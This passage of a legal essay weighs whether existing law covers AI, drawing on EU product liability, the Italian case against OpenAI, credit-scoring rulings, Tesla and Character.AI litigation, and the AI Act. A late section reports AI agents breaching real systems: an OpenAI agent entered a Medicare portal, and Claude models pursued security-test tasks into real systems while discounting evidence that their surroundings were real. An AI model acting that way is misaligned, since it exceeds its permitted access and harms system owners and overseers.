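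In the 2023 discussion, Tafani called OpenAI's documents an admission of deception, because in them the company concedes that the word "hallucinations" may give people a wrong idea of how the model works. This makes it harder for OpenAI to plead ignorance, but it is not an admission of misleading advertising, which would depend on what the company told its customers.

Product safety law is relevant to the advice about bleach. In May 2023, the month of Tafani's essay, the EU adopted Regulation 2023/988, which allows companies to sell consumers only safe products and lets authorities order dangerous ones off the market. It has applied since December 2024, and before then an older directive imposed a similar general duty. The regulation lists a product's "learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors to consider when judging its safety. It would clearly cover a talking toy that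 gave the same advice. A chatbot on a website is a harder case, because the regulation defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software. These rules would not help the dentist, because they protect health and safety, not reputation.

The injured man would seek compensation under the 1985 directive. He would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this seems to include a product that gives advice which, when followed, fills a bathroom with chlorine.

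Borghi's difficulty is with the word "product", which the directive defined as movable goods and electricity. Lawyers had disputed for decades whether this included software, especially software not supplied on a disk. Borghi noticed that the FTC called ChatGPT a "product" rather than a "service", but an American agency's choice of words could not settle the meaning of a European directive.

A European precedent weighs against product liability for a chatbot's advice. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. A man injured by a chatbot's advice could reply that a chatbot's whole function is to produce answers,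 whereas a newspaper is a physical object that happens to carry advice. He might also sue for negligence under Italian law, but would then have to prove fault.

Tafani is right that existing law applied to both victims. But the man with damaged lungs had a less certain claim than the dentist did, only partly because of a lack of precedents.

### Who has to prove what

The injured man has a copy of the conversation, but a job applicant rejected by a program may not know that the program exists, let alone why it ranked her low. If she sues the maker over a defect, she needs technical evidence that only the maker holds. Tafani's own view that machine-learning systems are opaque strengthens this objection, because if even experts cannot trace an error to its source, an ordinary claimant will struggle to prove what caused it.

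However, opacity harms whichever side has to explain the result. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, so an inexplicable model puts the lender at a disadvantage. Under the 1985 directive, the injured person carried the burden of proof, which benefited the maker of an inexplicable product. Whether existing law was adequate therefore depended heavily on how each statute had assigned that burden, often long before machine learning was common.

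Public authorities can demand evidence that individuals cannot get, but they also have limits. The FTC had roughly 1,200 staff in 2023 to police most of the American economy, fewer than at the end of the 1970s. To investigate OpenAI, it sent the company a 20-page demand that, by Borghi's count, contained 49 questions and 17 requests for documents, and asked, among other things, what the company meant by "hallucination". An agency that starts out knowing so little about a product will usually act after the product has reached the public.

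### The presumption of illegality

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose a presumption of illegality that would reverse this order. The maker of a high-risk AI system would have to prove the system lawful before selling it. In Tafani's account, the proof would also cover the system's legal basis and purposes, and the duty would fall first on companies whose size gives them powers like a state's.

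The presumption would answer much of the objection about proof. The company knows how it built the system and can test it, so it would have to produce the evidence, and it could not sell a system it had not explained. Drug manufacturers already have to demonstrate safety and efficacy before selling a drug. But useful systems would also have to wait, and small companies might find the evidence harder to afford than the large ones that Tafani wants to restrain.

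Tafani endorsed the proposal in 2022, with reservations. She wrote that individual rights would not necessarily prevail, but that the proposal had the merit of calling things by their name. She approved that it puts specific legal rights ahead of a general "principle of innovation", which she regards as a way to disguise the interests of large companies.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with her claim that nobody needs to wait for new laws. Part of it was already law in 2023. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully, fairly and accurately, and to assess high-risk processing before starting it. But no general rule required the maker of a high-risk AI system to prove its case before selling it. Legislators would have to create that duty and define "AI" and "high risk", which would put them back in the race that Tafani says they always lose.

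Tafani can consistently argue that companies must obey existing law now, whatever legislators do later, and still want a stricter law. A motorist must likewise keep to today's speed limit while parliament debates a lower one. But she cannot claim without qualification that demands for new AI laws mainly help companies to delay, because she supports a presumption that only a new law could introduce. Her objection has to be narrower, against laws written in response to each new product or laws that companies use as an excuse to ignore the rules already in force.

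## What courts, regulators and legislators have done since 2023

### The Italian case against OpenAI

By the time Tafani's essay appeared in May 2023, Italy had blocked ChatGPT and then lifted the block. The case continued for three more years and became the main European test of whether an authority can enforce a general law against a company that sells generative AI.

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed the service there. The Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order in a statement of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and ask users their age. Its legal basis for training on users' data had to be consent or legitimate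 interests, not its contract with them. It also had to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, ask it to correct false personal data that the chatbot had generated, or to erase the data if correction was technically impossible. The Garante based these conditions on the GDPR, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April.

After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about how it used their data and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI had also failed to report the March 2023 bug to the Garante and to run an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

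OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it. The judge, Damiana Colla, considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the wrong authority had issued the fine. Under the GDPR, a company can face the authorities of every member state unless it has a base in the EU, in which case the "one-stop shop" rule makes it answer mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when the Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February, nine months before the fine.

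The Garante had sent Ireland the file on the infringements it regarded as continuing and kept those it regarded as finished. Colla rejected this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. Otherwise, she reasoned, a court would have to examine how long each infringement had lasted to determine which authority was entitled to pursue it.

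OpenAI therefore won without any court deciding whether it had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, questions whether it can. The Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish base, but the conduct around the launch of ChatGPT ended before Ireland recognised that base. If the commentary is right, nobody may now be able to punish that conduct.

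The Garante's case against OpenAI failed over how the EU divides power among its authorities. Colla did not hold that AI falls outside the GDPR. OpenAI had disputed whether the GDPR's territorial reach covered it from the day it launched ChatGPT, but she left that point undecided. The rules on personal data existed and the Garante had applied them, so the outcome fits neither category in Tafani's distinction between a legal vacuum and legal vagueness.

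The fine was also the only final GDPR decision on the period when companies launched generative AI, according to *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had opened investigations in 2023 but had published no decisions on that period by March 2026. The 2023 block achieved more than the fine did, because within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. According to the same analysis, OpenAI probably would not have made these changes voluntarily.

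The Garante has continued to act against companies without a European base. At the start of 2025, it restricted two Chinese companies' use of Italians' data in DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). In July 2026, it fined Character Technologies, an American company whose chatbots play fictional characters, €158,000 (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *AI*). The violations included poor information for users and weak protection for children.

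### Credit scores, cars and chatbots in court

The EU's Court of Justice gave Tafani's argument its clearest support in December 2023. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA kept the details secret. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, but SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision, because it only supplied the score and the lender decided whether to lend.

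The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to. The judges closed that gap by interpreting a rule whose earliest version dates from 1995. Tafani says courts should deal with vagueness through this kind of interpretation, but the decision came about five years after the woman's complaint. The ruling doesn't prohibit credit scoring. Companies may still automate such decisions with the person's explicit consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where national law allows it with safeguards.

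The Court went further in February 2025, in a case that began when a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, a court or authority must see it and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

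In the United States, a jury applied ordinary product liability law to Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately of its dangers.

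Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jurors put most of the blame on him and 33 per cent on Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), they awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

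Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. The attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) to an expansion of product liability that would oblige car makers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Nobody in this dispute argues that driver assistance is exempt from the law.

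*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters in the company's app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

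This distinction resembles the one the EU's Court of Justice drew between the newspaper and its advice about horseradish, although an app has many more design features that could be faulty than a printed newspaper does. Conway's ruling supports Tafani's argument but carries limited authority. It came before any trial and binds no other court, and no appeal court will review it because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

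### The Federal Trade Commission's change of course

The FTC followed its 2023 warnings with a set of cases in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which had sold a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed to stop making such claims without evidence.

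Another was against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC argued that the company had given its users the means to deceive others with fake reviews, not that it had exaggerated what its software could do. Rytr accepted an order banning it from selling a review-writing feature. In December 2025, under a chairman appointed by President Trump, the FTC cancelled the order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the agency to review earlier cases for such burdens.

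The FTC continued to police false claims. In April 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. In tests on general text, the detector was right 53 per cent of the time. That August, the FTC sued Air AI over promises that its software could replace human sales staff and make money for buyers.

The commission therefore still pursues sellers who lie about a product, which is the conduct that Tafani's argument from defective products most directly concerns. But it has proceeded case by case and has not treated whole categories of AI as fraudulent, which she had reported it would do.

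Federal policy on discrimination changed more. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group and intent need not be proved. Hiring software is most likely to produce cases of this kind, and the joint statement of 2023 centred on them. Congress had not changed the statutes, so private claimants could still sue. Derek Mobley, who says Workday's screening software rejected him more than a hundred times, won permission in May 2025 to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age discrimination claim.

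### What the new European laws add

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, leaves the GDPR and the existing rules on compensation in place and adds further duties. Since February 2025, it has banned a short list of practices, including predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data.

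The largest addition concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or score borrowers. Before selling one, the maker must test it, document it, manage its risks and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. This is a weak form of the presumption of illegality that Tafani endorsed, because the system is unlawful until the maker has taken these steps. In most cases, though, makers assess their own systems. The Act also permits much of the predictive optimisation that she wanted to ban.

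These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The delay supports Tafani's warning about waiting for special laws, because an applicant whom a program rejects today has to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, both older than the Act. But the delay also helps her critics, because no older law requires a maker to produce this evidence before selling, and applicants will go without it for longer.

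Tafani's critics were largely right about the old product liability law. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it settles the dispute about software by explicitly counting software as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on the buyer's device or on the company's servers. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a maker that still controls the software through updates cannot escape liability on the grounds that a later update introduced the defect.

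The new directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can make the same presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The man who breathed chlorine would still have to use the 1985 directive, because his chatbot was on the market in 2023. Someone injured in the same way by a chatbot released next year would have a better claim under the new directive, though not a certain one. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so a company could argue that the claim is about bad information, and the claimant would have to argue that the software that generated it was defective. The new directive would not help the dentist, because it covers death, injury,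 property damage and loss of data, but not reputation.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims fall outside product liability and require proof of fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". National law still applies to these claims, as Tafani would expect, but claimants still face the difficulties of proof that the directive was meant to ease.

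### When agents left their makers' control

Most of these cases concern systems that answered a question, scored a person or steered a car. In 2026, the leading companies' models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Some entered other people's computer systems.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

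Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

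"Out of control" is a fair description of such an agent, because its maker neither intended what it did nor stopped it in time. But people at Anthropic had chosen to build the models, test these particular skills and run the tests on a system that turned out to have an internet connection. A company can control those decisions even when it does not control what the model does next, and they are enough to make it answerable.

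The law has long dealt with things that escape their owners. Under article 2052 of the Italian Civil Code, the owner of an animal must pay for the damage it does, even if it has strayed or escaped, unless the owner proves that an unforeseeable event caused the damage. Nobody has to decide whether the animal is responsible. Tafani would dislike comparing software to a living creature, but the rule supports her argument because losing control of the animal does not excuse the owner.

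Product liability law does contain an excuse of this kind. Under both the old directive and the new one, a maker can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company whose agent behaved in a wholly new way might try this defence, but it would be hard to sustain for a kind of failure the industry has already documented in public.

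The word "product" also fits the Anthropic incidents poorly because the harm happened in tests, and European product liability begins only when a company puts something on the market or into service. The owner of a system that a model entered during a test would need a different rule, such as negligence or article 2050 of the Italian civil code, which makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity pay for the damage unless they took every suitable precaution. Ordinary law can therefore apply to an AI system that is not yet a product, though criminal law is less useful because hacking offences usually require intent and nobody at the company intended the intrusion.

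### From awakening to private governments

Tafani was less hopeful by 2025. In slides from May of that year, she still cited the 2023 joint statement as proof that AI is not exempt from the law. But in a preprint from the same month, *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* (Tafani, 2025), she does not describe an awakening. She returns to the legal bubble, the companies' bet that the law will give way, and adds that in the United States the companies' place in the military economy gives the government another reason to yield.

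Tafani's explanation has shifted from the law to the power behind it. She draws on the philosopher Benedetto Croce's view that law always results from relations of force and consent, and on the American jurist Louis Brandeis's view that concentrated economic power is incompatible with democracy. On this reasoning, asking a monopoly to behave well is already a political defeat, because it accepts the monopoly's existence. She concludes that the only democratic approach to AI is an anti-monopoly one.

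Tafani still holds that the misalignment to worry about is between the monopolies' interests and the public's. She adds that only a captured regulator, such as the European Commission, could give priority to a misaligned artificial mind. The incidents of 2026 give reason to worry about both kinds of misalignment. The agents' behaviour was itself the problem, whatever one calls the software, but a government that waits three months to learn of a breach in its own health system has reason to worry about the company's interests too.

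The evidence on whether the law is giving way is mixed. Italy's fine was overturned on a question of competence, and the *Benavides* verdict has so far survived opposition from three states and the business lobby. The FTC's reversal on Rytr and the postponed duties in the AI Act fit Tafani's account better, although the Act's duties were new and companies were not yet violating them. The closest match is the Commission's November 2025 proposal to state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights and let people object. But if the Parliament and the member states accept the proposal, AI companies will have a much firmer legal basis for training on personal data than OpenAI had when it launched ChatGPT.
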